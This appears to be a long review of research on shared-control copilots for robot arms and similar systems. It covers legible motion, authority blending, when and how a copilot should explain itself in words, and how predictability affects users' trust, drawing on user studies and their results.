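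If a copilot gains authority as its confidence grows, users lose authority and end up fighting the assistance when the copilot is confident but wrong, as *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes. A copilot that helps only when it is very sure causes fewer fights but also gives less help, and it is hard to find a setting in between.

The copilot can be confident about the wrong goal when the pilot's actual goal isn't on its list. If the pilot wants a napkin that isn't listed, the copilot may still give the cup a probability of 95%, because the bottle fits the pilot's pushes even worse. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) identifies this problem and proposes basing the copilot's authority on how well the most likely goal explains the pilot's input, rather than on how far that goal is ahead of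 the others. Liu and colleagues use the probability of the most likely goal, so their copilot could swing confidently towards the cup while the pilot is trying to reach the napkin.

### What happened when people tried it

In a simulation, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two targets, which were about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point. Each person made five attempts at each of three settings of λ, in random order and without knowing which setting they were using. Halfway through each attempt, the simulation paused and participants answered whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. They later tried each setting once more and rated it.

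| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Identified the inferred goal | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (1–10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration (1–10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people identified the inferred goal about as often as they would have by guessing between the two targets (50%), so they learned almost nothing about it from the motion. Legible motion made the goal clear to almost everyone, and the average size of their joystick inputs fell by 47%. Raising λ from 5 to 10 did not significantly improve understanding or reduce effort any further. Some participants found the strongest setting too assertive and preferred the milder one, although its movements were a little less clear.

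A participant who thinks the copilot has understood them will name their own target as the one it inferred, and will be right whenever the copilot is right. To show that people can read the goal from the movement, rather than just feel understood, a study must include attempts in which the copilot infers the wrong target.

The second experiment used a real arm and two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Fifteen people made five reaches with ordinary assistance and five with λ = 1. Stopping the arm to ask questions could have been unsafe, so the researchers didn't directly measure whether people knew the inferred goal. With λ = 1, average intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25 and collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. Effort fell by 27%, but the average reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9).

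Effort here is the average input over the reach, so it would fall somewhat even if people pushed the same total amount over a longer time. Multiplying average effort by average duration suggests that the total amount of pushing fell by about 18%. For someone who finds a joystick tiring, that reduction is probably worth an extra second. A surgeon or a player in a fast game might not accept the delay, and neither experiment tested people under time pressure.

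### Pilots who resist the exaggeration

Liu and colleagues present their work as the first to bring legibility into shared autonomy, though earlier research had taken steps in this direction. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extended the mathematics of legibility to assistive teleoperation, where a robot helps the person controlling it remotely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, used exaggerated assistance on a robot arm to teach people how to steer it.

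Their copilot could infer the goal faster if the pilot pushed to the outer side of an object instead of straight at it. The copilot moved the arm that way while helping with the reach, rather than explaining this, so that the pilot might copy it. It chose the step that would most increase the probability it assigned to the most likely goal, as long as the step didn't sacrifice too much progress. The permitted loss of progress shrank to zero as the arm approached the object, so the exaggeration came early and then faded.

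Each of the study's 27 participants had ordinary assistance, ordinary assistance plus written instructions, or the exaggerated assistance. In a task with a soup can and a notepad, the group with exaggerated assistance was the most likely to reach the right object with few inputs. It also did best when the copilot expected a much stranger input, a side-to-side wiggle whose size indicated the goal. But people hardly used what they had learned when they later steered to new positions without assistance.

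Eight of the nine people in the exaggerated group adapted after one or two reaches. The ninth never adapted, was often confused when the arm changed course, and pushed the opposite way to cancel the guidance and go directly to the object. Pushing back like this makes the arm's movement harder to read and gives the copilot misleading evidence about the goal. Jonnavittula and Losey think written instructions could help people like this by explaining why the arm deviates. A designer who uses legible motion could give this explanation before the first session, since an unexplained swing to the side looks much like the unexplained drift it is meant to replace.

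### Crowded tables and confident mistakes

Liu and colleagues placed their two objects so that a direct path to either would be ambiguous, while a sideways swing would show which one the copilot was heading for. This was the right way to test the idea, but it also created the conditions most favorable to legible motion. If the objects had been far apart, ordinary assistance would have revealed more of the copilot's goal by itself.

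More objects make the problem harder. If the worked example had a third object, C, at (10, 0), midway between the other two, C would become the strongest rival to A, and the score of the 45-degree step would drop from 0.75 to about 0.36. If the copilot has inferred that C is the goal, it has no useful way to exaggerate its movement, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the neighbouring objects. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same for the middle one of several goals, where the most legible path was the direct one.

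The goal is even harder to tell from the arm's movement when the objects are in a line. If the cup is 10 units straight ahead and the bottle is 12 units away right behind it, no single step scores above about 0.05 for either. The pilot has to wait until the arm slows down at the cup or goes round it. A box on a screen can show which object is the goal before the arm moves.

Legible motion can also bring a robot closer to obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the legible path passed much closer to an obstacle than the expected path did, because the planner had to get past it on the side that revealed the goal. Passing that close to a full glass could alarm someone piloting a robot arm.

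The most serious gap is that neither of Liu and colleagues' experiments tested a copilot that was confident and wrong. They acknowledge that legible motion could make such a mistake more conspicuous and harder to override. Being conspicuous is an advantage, since the pilot can react sooner. The authority rule is the more worrying part. Suppose α has reached 0.8, and the pilot pushes at full speed in exactly the opposite direction to the copilot. The blended command is

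0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6

The arm keeps moving the copilot's way at 60% of full speed. It turns back only once the pilot's pushes have lowered the belief enough to bring α below 0.5. If the pilot lets go, which is a natural reaction when the arm keeps going the wrong way, the copilot gets complete control. A safer rule would reduce α at once whenever the pilot pushes firmly against the arm. Tests with deliberately wrong inferences are needed to find out whether people notice the mistake in time.

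### Movement or a display

Liu and colleagues prefer movement because displays need extra hardware and divide the pilot's attention between steering and monitoring. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) provides some evidence that movement works on people who are busy. Participants walked up and down a hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. In one version, the robot moved early and clearly to one side to show how it would pass. In another, it only avoided collisions. Of the 90 participants, 45 also listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone.

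The researchers measured how many seconds before their closest point the walker and robot were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance. For the distracted walkers, this was 2.35 seconds with the clearest signalling and 0.81 seconds without it. For the others, it was 1.63 and 0.28 seconds. But the distracted walkers' ratings of the robot did not differ significantly between the versions, so a designer who relied on questionnaires would have missed the signalling's effect on them.

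Goyal and colleagues model inattention as a blurring of the observer's belief. Lowering β from 5 to 1 in the worked example has a similar effect and cuts the likelihood ratio of the 45-degree step from 2.13 to 1.16. In theory, a distracted pilot should therefore learn much less from the same step. The hallway results showed no sign of a smaller benefit for distracted people, but those people were walking past a robot, not steering one.

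The hallway study also shows that a robot can make the wrong thing legible. Another version, tried only by the undistracted group, signalled the robot's destination. It did no better than plain collision avoidance, at 0.08 seconds, because the direct path down a hallway already shows which end the robot is heading for. People wanted to know on which side it would pass. A pilot who already knows the arm is reaching for the cup may likewise want to know something else, such as whether the arm will go in front of the bottle or behind it. The alternatives in L should then be the two routes rather than the two objects.

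Several results favour displays. Belsare and colleagues object that designers often assume people can easily infer the goal from the movement. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues compared movement with other signals on a four-legged robot. They showed 210 people short videos and asked them to predict the robot's next action, such as turning left or letting a pedestrian go first.

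| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or bowing | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

Body movement tripled the number of correct answers, but people were slightly less confident in their answers than with no signal. Text and speech were easy to interpret because they named the next action. The researchers had not optimised the body movements, and they warn that using online videos may overstate how well the explicit signals work. Viewers could also give the screen their full attention, which a pilot can't. The 44% is not comparable with the 96% in Liu and colleagues' simulation, where people chose between two targets and knew which one they wanted.

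No one has yet compared legible motion with a display on the same robot-arm task. Liu and colleagues compared legible motion only with silent assistance, and Belsare and colleagues compared displays on an arm that moved normally. Legible motion looks most useful when the pilot has to keep watching the arm, there are only two or three well-spread objects, and an extra second doesn't matter. On a crowded table, a marker on the inferred object is the better choice. Using both may add little, because Cohen and colleagues found that a second, matching signal did not make predictions more accurate than text or speech alone. The arm would also still take the longer path.

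## Explaining in words: what to say and when

A box around the bottle, or a swing of the arm towards it, shows the pilot what the copilot has inferred, but not why. Both airline pilots and game players wanted to know the reason. The copilot can explain it in words, but the arm keeps moving while the copilot speaks.

### How many words fit into a reach

A copilot speaking at an ordinary conversational pace of 150 words a minute takes 0.4 seconds to say each word. The robot arm in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* moved at 5 centimetres a second. At that speed, the arm takes 10 seconds to reach half a metre and moves 2 centimetres during each spoken word.

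| Message | Words | Time | Distance the arm covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bottle" | 1 | 0.4 s | 2 cm |
| "Bottle, maybe cup" | 3 | 1.2 s | 6 cm |
| "Going round the cup to the bottle" | 7 | 2.8 s | 14 cm |
| A sentence giving the confidence for both objects | 21 | 8.4 s | 42 cm |

One of Belsare and colleagues' participants found sentences like the one in the last row too distracting to work with. If the copilot starts saying it when the arm sets off, the arm is 8 centimetres from the object by the time the copilot finishes.

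There is usually less time than that, because the copilot needs some joystick input before it can infer a goal, and the pilot needs time to react. Let T be the length of the reach, t the moment when the inference settles, and r the time the pilot needs to understand the message and steer away. The longest message that still leaves room for a correction has

n = (T − t − r) / 0.4

words. If the inference settles halfway through a ten-second reach and the pilot needs three seconds, n is 5. The order of those five words matters too. "Bottle, because you pushed right" gives the goal first, so the pilot can start correcting before hearing the reason.

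Before the reach, the arm is still, so a longer message only makes the pilot wait. The waits add up, since a ten-word sentence before each of twenty reaches in a meal takes 80 seconds in total. Anything that stays true for the whole session is better said once, at the start. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), where people directed an arm by looking at objects, one participant felt reassured on learning that the robot would not reach past the table, and another said that knowing this kept the movement from being scary. After the reach, the copilot can talk for as long as the pilot wants to listen.

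The copilot also needs time to compose the message. Belsare and colleagues filled fixed templates with the object's name and confidence score, partly to keep the delay short. The puzzle companion that Zhang, Zhao and Simeone tested used a language model and took three to five seconds to reply in a discussion. This arm would travel 15 to 25 centimetres in that time. Templates are the safer choice while the arm is moving, and a language model can write the messages once it stops.

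### Tasks that leave time to read

Some of the clearest requests for explanations come from tasks in which nothing moves while the user is reading. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* used one such task, the puzzle *Rush Hour*, in which players slide cars around a small grid to let a red car out. Its 66 participants worked online in three groups of 22. One group had no help. Another could press a button to have the AI make a chosen number of moves. The third chose in advance how long they could be idle before the AI stepped in. Each puzzle started with a $3 budget, which shrank by one cent per second and five cents per AI move. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus.

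Five of the 44 people who had the AI's help called for explanations, and eight thought some of its moves were random or pointless. One suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose, and another couldn't always tell whether it was helping. In fact, every move the AI made was part of a shortest solution from the current position. The purpose of a good move in this puzzle may not be clear until many moves later, so an observer can easily mistake it for a bad one.

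Some participants also complained that the AI was slow, although it took no more than a second per move. Speaking a reason for every move would have made it several times slower. The study recommends conveying the intermediate goal of a whole sequence of moves instead. People asked for about six moves at a time, so one phrase, such as "clearing the bottom row", might cover a whole request. The AI could say it after finishing the moves, when four to five seconds passed on average before the next one, which is long enough for ten to thirteen words.

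*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two copilots for office and design software. The automatic one tried to do the whole task from a typed request. The guided one gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the relevant buttons, and offered to automate the trivial steps. Twenty people used both copilots in Google Sheets and in the design program Figma, which none of them had used before.

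| Measure | Automatic | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the Sheets task completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Average share of the Figma task completed | 20% | 55% |
| People who finished the Sheets task | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Trial-and-error attempts, all participants | 192 | 89 |

Most participants felt more in control with the guided copilot (18 of 20 in Sheets and 16 in Figma). With the automatic copilot, three-quarters of the trial-and-error attempts involved undoing its mistakes, and six people gave up on it.

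This is weaker evidence for explanation than it looks, because the guided copilot explained more but also automated less, and either difference could have produced the result. The automatic copilot also often failed on requests with several parts, and Khurana and colleagues kept those failures to match the products of the time. An automatic copilot that usually succeeded would give people far less to undo.

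Neither task resembles steering. The puzzle's budget put players under time pressure, but the cars didn't move while people thought, and spreadsheet users can take their time. These studies are good evidence that people want reasons for actions they don't understand, but they don't show that a pilot could take in a reason while steering with a joystick.

### The action, the reason or both

Driving is closer to shared control, and researchers have studied spoken explanations there for longer. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment in which 64 students drove a simulator for about half an hour. The car braked by itself when it detected an obstacle or a pedestrian, and the students did the rest of the driving. There were four groups of 16. One heard "Car is braking" (the action), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (the reason), a third heard both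 in one sentence, and the fourth heard no message.

Students who heard only the action drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason drove best, averaging 1.06 times, but had the most negative feelings about the drive. Those who heard only the reason had the most positive feelings. Students who heard a reason, with or without the action, also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable.

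Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. That would be a serious side effect for a copilot, whose pilot has to keep steering, but the evidence is thin because only one of the six measures of safe driving differed significantly. Their conclusion that reasons improve driving is only partly true, because adding the reason to the action helped, but the reason alone made no difference compared with silence.

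Drivers may have disliked the full message partly because it took too long to say. The alert came about a second before the braking. "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds to say, but "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8, so the car would have started braking before the driver heard the reason. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 38 metres in 2.8 seconds.

Drivers could also hear the simulated brakes and feel the pedal, so they learned little from "Car is braking." With a robot arm, the pilot can see it moving right and doesn't need to be told, but can't see that it is going for the bottle. While the arm is moving, the copilot should name the goal, and add a reason only when the movement would otherwise look wrong, as with a detour.

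### Speaking at once, later or not at all

Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says in DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that explanations build trust only if the car gives them before it acts. But an explanation given afterwards can still help the pilot recognise the same action next time, as with the handbrake turn in *Rocket League*.

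*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested whether a car should speak at all. Its 41 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. On some rides, the car announced every event immediately. On the others, it followed a selective policy, fixed in advance, of speaking at once, waiting 20 seconds or keeping quiet, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. Passengers rated each event from 1 to 7. In the table, the first number in each pair is for immediate speech and the second is for the selective policy.

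| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
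| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Delaying a message made it less of an interruption without significantly reducing its usefulness. Silence reduced interruption further but scored lower on usefulness, as would be expected without a message. Average trust was almost identical under the two policies (4.95 and 4.96).

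Passengers disagreed about what silence meant. One didn't need the car to narrate what was obvious through the windscreen. Another trusted the car least when it was silent, because nothing showed that it had noticed the event. People who already trusted automated cars viewed the selective policy much more favourably (trust had a correlation of 0.79 with how appropriate they found it). A copilot could therefore let its pilot choose how much it says. The risk is that a pilot who trusts it too much will choose silence and miss the messages that would correct that trust.

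Passengers heard the same recording for the emergency vehicle at the same moment under both policies, but found it slightly more interrupting under the selective one. Perhaps a voice stands out more after a period of silence, which would be useful for a warning.

A 20-second delay suits a passenger, but a robot arm would make two more reaches before the explanation came. It would be better to explain the next time the arm is still, such as just after a grasp. The copilot would also have to name the event ("I went round the glass"), since the pilot may be thinking about something else by then.

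### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can be wrong even when the copilot's action is right. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of a simulated automated car that drove correctly throughout. Each participant watched nine scenes, each in three versions. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. It said so in the correct version, but in the second it said it was braking for a cyclist, and in the third it said it was merging right because of a cyclist.

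| Rating | All correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving was identical. Confidence fell further when the announced action would have caused an accident. This effect seems fairly reasonable, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. If a car announces a cyclist when there is a pedestrian, a passenger can't tell whether the car misidentified the pedestrian or only described them wrongly.

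These mistakes were easy to catch because the pedestrian was in plain view. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. A pilot can check the word "bottle" by watching where the arm goes, but would find it much harder to check a claim that the last three pushes fitted the bottle better than the cup.

The main worry about explanations written by language models is that they can sound fluent whether or not they give the real reason. *What's Happening* (2025) found that people trusted a simulated automated car more when it explained its actions through a language model's voice and a display, but higher trust doesn't show that the explanations were true. The participants were mostly young to middle-aged people from colleges and universities. The voice and display were also tested together, so it isn't clear which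 of them raised trust.

The best way to keep an explanation truthful is to take the reason from the quantities that the controller used. If a copilot tracks the probabilities that the user wants the cup or the bottle, it can report them, and a language model only needs to put them into words. But Nexto, the *Rocket League* bot, and Yoneda and colleagues' diffusion copilot have no inferred goal to report. A language model that watched either of them and supplied reasons would be guessing, much as a human spectator would. Such a copilot can truthfully announce what it is doing, but a designer should be wary of letting it explain why.

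### Letting the pilot answer back

A reason is more useful if the pilot can dispute it. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for this on a wheelchair-mounted arm. The user asks in ordinary words why the robot can't do something, and a language model looks for the answer in the robot's own records:

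1. Is the object in the robot's database? The robot doesn't know what a pineapple is, so it can't grasp one.
2. Is the action possible after all? If so, the robot tells the user.
3. Does the robot currently see the object? It may know about purple mugs without having found one on this table.
4. Is a condition missing? To pour from a flask, the robot must believe that it is holding the flask. If no condition is missing, the robot was never trained for the action.

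The language model matches the user's words to the records, for instance by linking "greenish cup" to the object listed as a green mug. The explanation can still be wrong if a record is wrong, such as one that lists an open microwave as closed. But the explanation reports that record accurately, so the user can correct it by replying that the microwave is open. The robot then overwrites the record and carries on. If it has overlooked an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view or ask the user to guide the hand to the object.

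The robot relies on what the user says about the microwave, so a mistaken user could send the arm into a closed door. Checking the door again with the camera before the arm moves would reduce that risk. In the trial on the real robot, the experimenters did the talking, so the study doesn't show how users would phrase their questions or whether they would notice a wrong answer.

Other projects let users give instructions by speech or text. In *Assistron* (2026), people used spoken instructions and a joystick to rearrange objects into a layout that the robot didn't know. This halved the time they spent actively controlling the arm, compared with using the joystick alone. One recorded run contains six instructions, which suggests that people used speech for stages of the task rather than for individual movements.

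Participants in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) watched a simulated arm and then typed corrections, such as telling it to keep coffee away from electronics. They rated the system significantly better at understanding their intent than one of the alternatives. However, the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, so participants were correcting the robot to match someone else's wishes. In *QuickLAP* (2025), people corrected a simulated arm or car by hand while saying why. Physical corrections and words complement each other. For example, a push away from the cup could mean "avoid the cup" or "go to the bottle", and a few words make clear which the person meant.

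A spoken word can also carry more information than a push. In the earlier example of two objects close together, a push straight at one of them raised the copilot's belief in it from 50% to only 53%. If the pilot says "cup" and the speech recogniser confuses the two names one time in twenty, its belief in the cup rises to 95%. Zhang, Zhao and Simeone's companion took one to three seconds to respond to an order. This arm would move only 5 to 15 centimetres during that delay, so a spoken correction early in the reach would arrive in time. The pilot still needs another way to correct the arm, because some people can't speak clearly and any recogniser will sometimes make mistakes.

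### Reasons to say less

The most obvious objection to spoken explanation is that it distracts. In a direct comparison by Belsare and colleagues, participants rated pictures significantly more helpful than speech for understanding the robot's plan. Short messages and better timing answer much of the concern about distraction, but even a short message can arrive at a bad moment.

A designer can measure the distraction. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026), drivers on a real road talked to Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, while wearing eye-tracking glasses and responding to a repeated signal. Slower responses indicate that the conversation is taking up attention. The same test would work for someone controlling a robot arm with a joystick.

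Experts may have little use for explanations of things they already know. Some of Khurana and colleagues' advanced users wanted fewer steps and more automation. One professional didn't care how to make shapes in Figma and just wanted the work done. In a follow-up with ten people, the guided copilot skipped steps that the user had already completed, and all four experienced users appreciated this. But a researcher was secretly watching and choosing the next instruction, whereas real software would have to infer what the user already knew.

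Someone can be an expert at the task and still not understand the copilot. The clinicians who steered a guidewire with an AI agent knew the arteries well but were still unsure what the agent intended. Experts probably need fewer routine announcements than novices, but just as many warnings when the copilot does something unusual.

### Choosing the words and the moment

The evidence suggests a default for each of the main choices, although no one has tested the whole combination on a robot arm.

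| Choice | Default | When to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Action or reason | Name the goal while the arm moves | Add the reason if its cause is out of sight or the path looks wrong |
| Before or after | Before any action that the pilot might want to stop | Afterwards, if the aim is to teach the pilot for next time |
| Unprompted or on request | Unprompted when the inferred goal changes; fuller reasons on request | Unprompted reasons when the pilot keeps pushing against the arm |
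| Sentence or agreed word | One to three agreed words during movement | A sentence when the arm is still |

Steady pushing against the copilot's command suggests that the pilot wants something else. The copilot can detect it within a moment and respond by naming its goal. A pause isn't as dependable a sign of confusion. The idle timer worked in the puzzle because a player who stopped moving cars was probably stuck, but a pilot who lets go of the joystick may be happy with where the arm is going. Explaining only on request would avoid most interruptions, but it fails when people don't realise there is something to ask about, like the *Rocket League* player who took credit for the copilot's jump.

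Short messages work only if both partners know what they mean. Koo and colleagues call this "concurred abbreviation", where the driver learns beforehand that "Obstacle ahead" also means the car is about to brake. Das and colleagues' drone operators likewise understood shortened alerts because a briefing had told them what to expect. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) notes that older voice systems in cars made drivers memorise commands with fixed wording, so the list of messages to learn should be short.

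The wording should also be unambiguous. If the copilot says "cup", a new pilot might take the cup to be either the goal or an obstacle that the arm is about to avoid. Players made the same kind of mistake with the weapon in Emi's thought bubble. "Taking cup" and "avoiding cup" make the intention clear with one extra word, and the arm travels 2 centimetres in the time it takes to say it.

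## Making the copilot predictable enough to work with

Displays, movements that reveal intent and spoken explanations all inform the pilot of the copilot's choices without changing them. A designer can also make the choices themselves easier to predict. If an arm always goes for the nearest object unless the pilot pushes sideways, a pilot who knows this can predict where it will go without looking at a screen. Two of the *Rocket League* players who preferred the software copilot did so partly because they found it more predictable than the human one.

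It is hard to tell how much predictability helps, because a copilot that behaves consistently often performs better too. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of predictability and performance by building software agents that were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors.

### Consistent and erratic errors

The 30 participants, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which missiles fall on a row of cities. The agent moved a crosshair towards each missile, but the player could take over at any time, and only the player could fire. The crosshair changed colour to show who was moving it, so players had little reason to confuse the agent's aiming with their own.

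In simulations without a player, two of the agents hit about 70% of the missiles and two hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent's aim was off in a constant direction, such as above and to the right of the target, with some random scatter, while the other agent's errors were entirely random. A fifth agent had perfect aim. Participants first played alone and then with the five agents one at a time, in varying order, for three 90-second rounds each.

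| Partner | Missiles destroyed | Time the player held the crosshair | Workload | Trust (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 s | – | – |
| Accurate, consistent errors | 82% | 5.3 s | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Accurate, erratic errors | 72% | 10.6 s | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Inaccurate, consistent errors | 60% | 24.2 s | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Inaccurate, erratic errors | 58% | 27.7 s | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect aim | 98% | 1.0 s | 4.8 | 10.6 |

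Daronnat and colleagues label the agents inconsistently in places, and these figures follow the labels in their tables of results.

When the agent was accurate, results were significantly better on all four measures if its errors were consistent rather than erratic. Players alone destroyed 64% of the missiles, and the accurate agents alone destroyed about 70%. Players working with the erratic agent destroyed 72%, hardly more than the agent alone. With the consistent agent, they destroyed 82% and spent half as long correcting the aim.

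Predictability helped little when the agents were inaccurate. Players did slightly worse with these agents than without any help, and trusted the predictable and unpredictable ones equally little. The only benefit of consistent errors was a slightly lower workload. Daronnat and colleagues think they made these agents so inaccurate that players could hardly notice how the errors differed. Consistency might therefore help more with an agent that hits half its targets, but they didn't test one.

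### Why a constant error is easier to work with

A pilot can correct a constant error in advance. Suppose a robot arm misses its target by a fixed offset b plus random scatter with a standard deviation of σ. Its average squared error is

b² + σ²

An arm with an offset of 2 cm to the right and a scatter of 1 cm has an average squared error of 5 cm². An arm with no offset and a scatter of about 2.2 cm has the same average squared error. A pilot can cancel the first arm's offset by aiming 2 cm to the left, which reduces its typical error to 1 cm. The pilot can't correct for the second arm's scatter in advance, so its typical error stays at about 2.2 cm.

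The pilot can learn the offset quickly. The average miss over n reaches is typically within σ/√n of the true offset, which is half a centimetre after four reaches. The pilot can then correct for the offset before the arm moves. An erratic error has to appear before the pilot can correct it, which adds a reaction delay to every reach. This would explain why players in the missile game held the crosshair for less time and reported less workload with the consistent agent.

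When a copilot chooses between objects, a consistent preference is the equivalent of an offset. An arm that always favours the nearer object will be wrong whenever the pilot wants the farther one, but the pilot can learn to start those reaches with a wide push. If noise in the camera image makes the arm wrong just as often, the errors follow no pattern that the pilot can learn to correct for.

All this assumes that the pilot can see the pattern. Software that always gives the same output for the same input may still look erratic to someone who can't see the input. Nexto's jumps, for example, looked erratic when the ball was outside the camera's view.

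In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 participants search a hidden grid for odd circles while an agent searched alongside them. The agent either swept the grid row by row, wandered at random, or went straight to each odd circle in random order. This last path looked much like wandering, so the agent's capability was hard to see. In an earlier analysis, the researchers had found that people trusted capable agents more and also gave higher trust ratings to search patterns that were easier to read. The agent and the person searched separately, so this is only indirect evidence about shared control.

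### Good scores from a baffling partner

The card game Hanabi shows how widely people's preferences among AI partners can diverge from the partners' performance. Players cooperate to lay cards in order, but each sees only their partner's cards. They learn about their own cards from a limited supply of hints, so they must constantly work out why their partner gave a particular hint.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two programs, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules its programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game through trial and error, using a training method meant to help it cooperate well with partners it had not trained with.

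Scores with the two programs did not differ significantly. But players who compared them directly favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including trust, reliability and how well they understood it. They were evenly split on the eighth, mental workload. Comments suggest that some players found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it, and one complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

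Three players scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play. All three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, although one of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

Experienced players disliked Other-Play much more than novices did, while both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner that ignores the usual conventions. For example, some versions of Other-Play use a hint about a card's colour to signal a discard of the fifth card, which a person would have to watch many games to discover.

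The two programs differed in many ways, so the study can't show that predictability alone explains the preference. Its only question on predictability was whether the agent was a reliable teammate, which could mean several things. Nor does it show that designers should avoid learned copilots. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Hanabi agents with 241 players, and some of the learned agents were among the best rated. The team's score only weakly predicted the ratings. Visibly senseless moves lowered ratings sharply, and agents whose play was more varied tended to be rated higher.

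People therefore seem to want a partner whose moves make sense to them, rather than one that repeats the same few moves. The 2021 paper proposes adding a filter that blocks a learned agent's obvious mistakes. A filter on a robot arm could similarly block small back-and-forth movements that don't bring the arm closer to any object, unless it needs them to get into position.

### Other reasons for trust to rise

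People can trust a copilot more when it takes more of the control, even if they want to understand and direct it. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), 24 participants used a handle to steer a robot arm in the next room, following a target along a curve on a screen while tapping a rhythm on a keyboard. The arm blended each participant's commands with the robot's own. When the weight on the robot's command rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the average tracking error fell from 2.2 cm to 0.8 cm. Participants also trusted the robot more and reported less workload, although they noticed that it was acting more autonomously. Two objective measures of workload, tapping accuracy and pupil size, did not change.

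The robot had the exact curve in its software, and the person could see it on the screen, so the robot didn't have to infer a goal and the two had little to disagree about. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that trust may also have depended on performance, since people who tracked the curve less accurately trusted the robot less. Similarly, in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won a game with an AI teammate gave it an average trust rating of 3.36, and the others gave it 2.44. Pilots may not mind giving up control to an accurate copilot that is doing what they want, but a designer can learn little from that about an arm that might be going for the wrong object.

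Trust can also grow with practice. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, had 20 people guide a simulated robot through a disaster site to a victim and back, five times. They could drive the robot themselves or click a point on a map and let it drive there. For ten of them, the software could also take control or hand it back when the robot made less progress than its route planner predicted. An alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice announced every switch.

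After each trip, participants rated their trust and how well they and the robot understood each other's intentions.

| Average rating (1–5) | First trip | Fifth trip |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, software could switch | 4.60 | 4.90 |
| Trust, only the person could switch | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| Understanding, software could switch | 4.15 | 4.80 |
| Understanding, only the person could switch | 4.25 | 4.70 |

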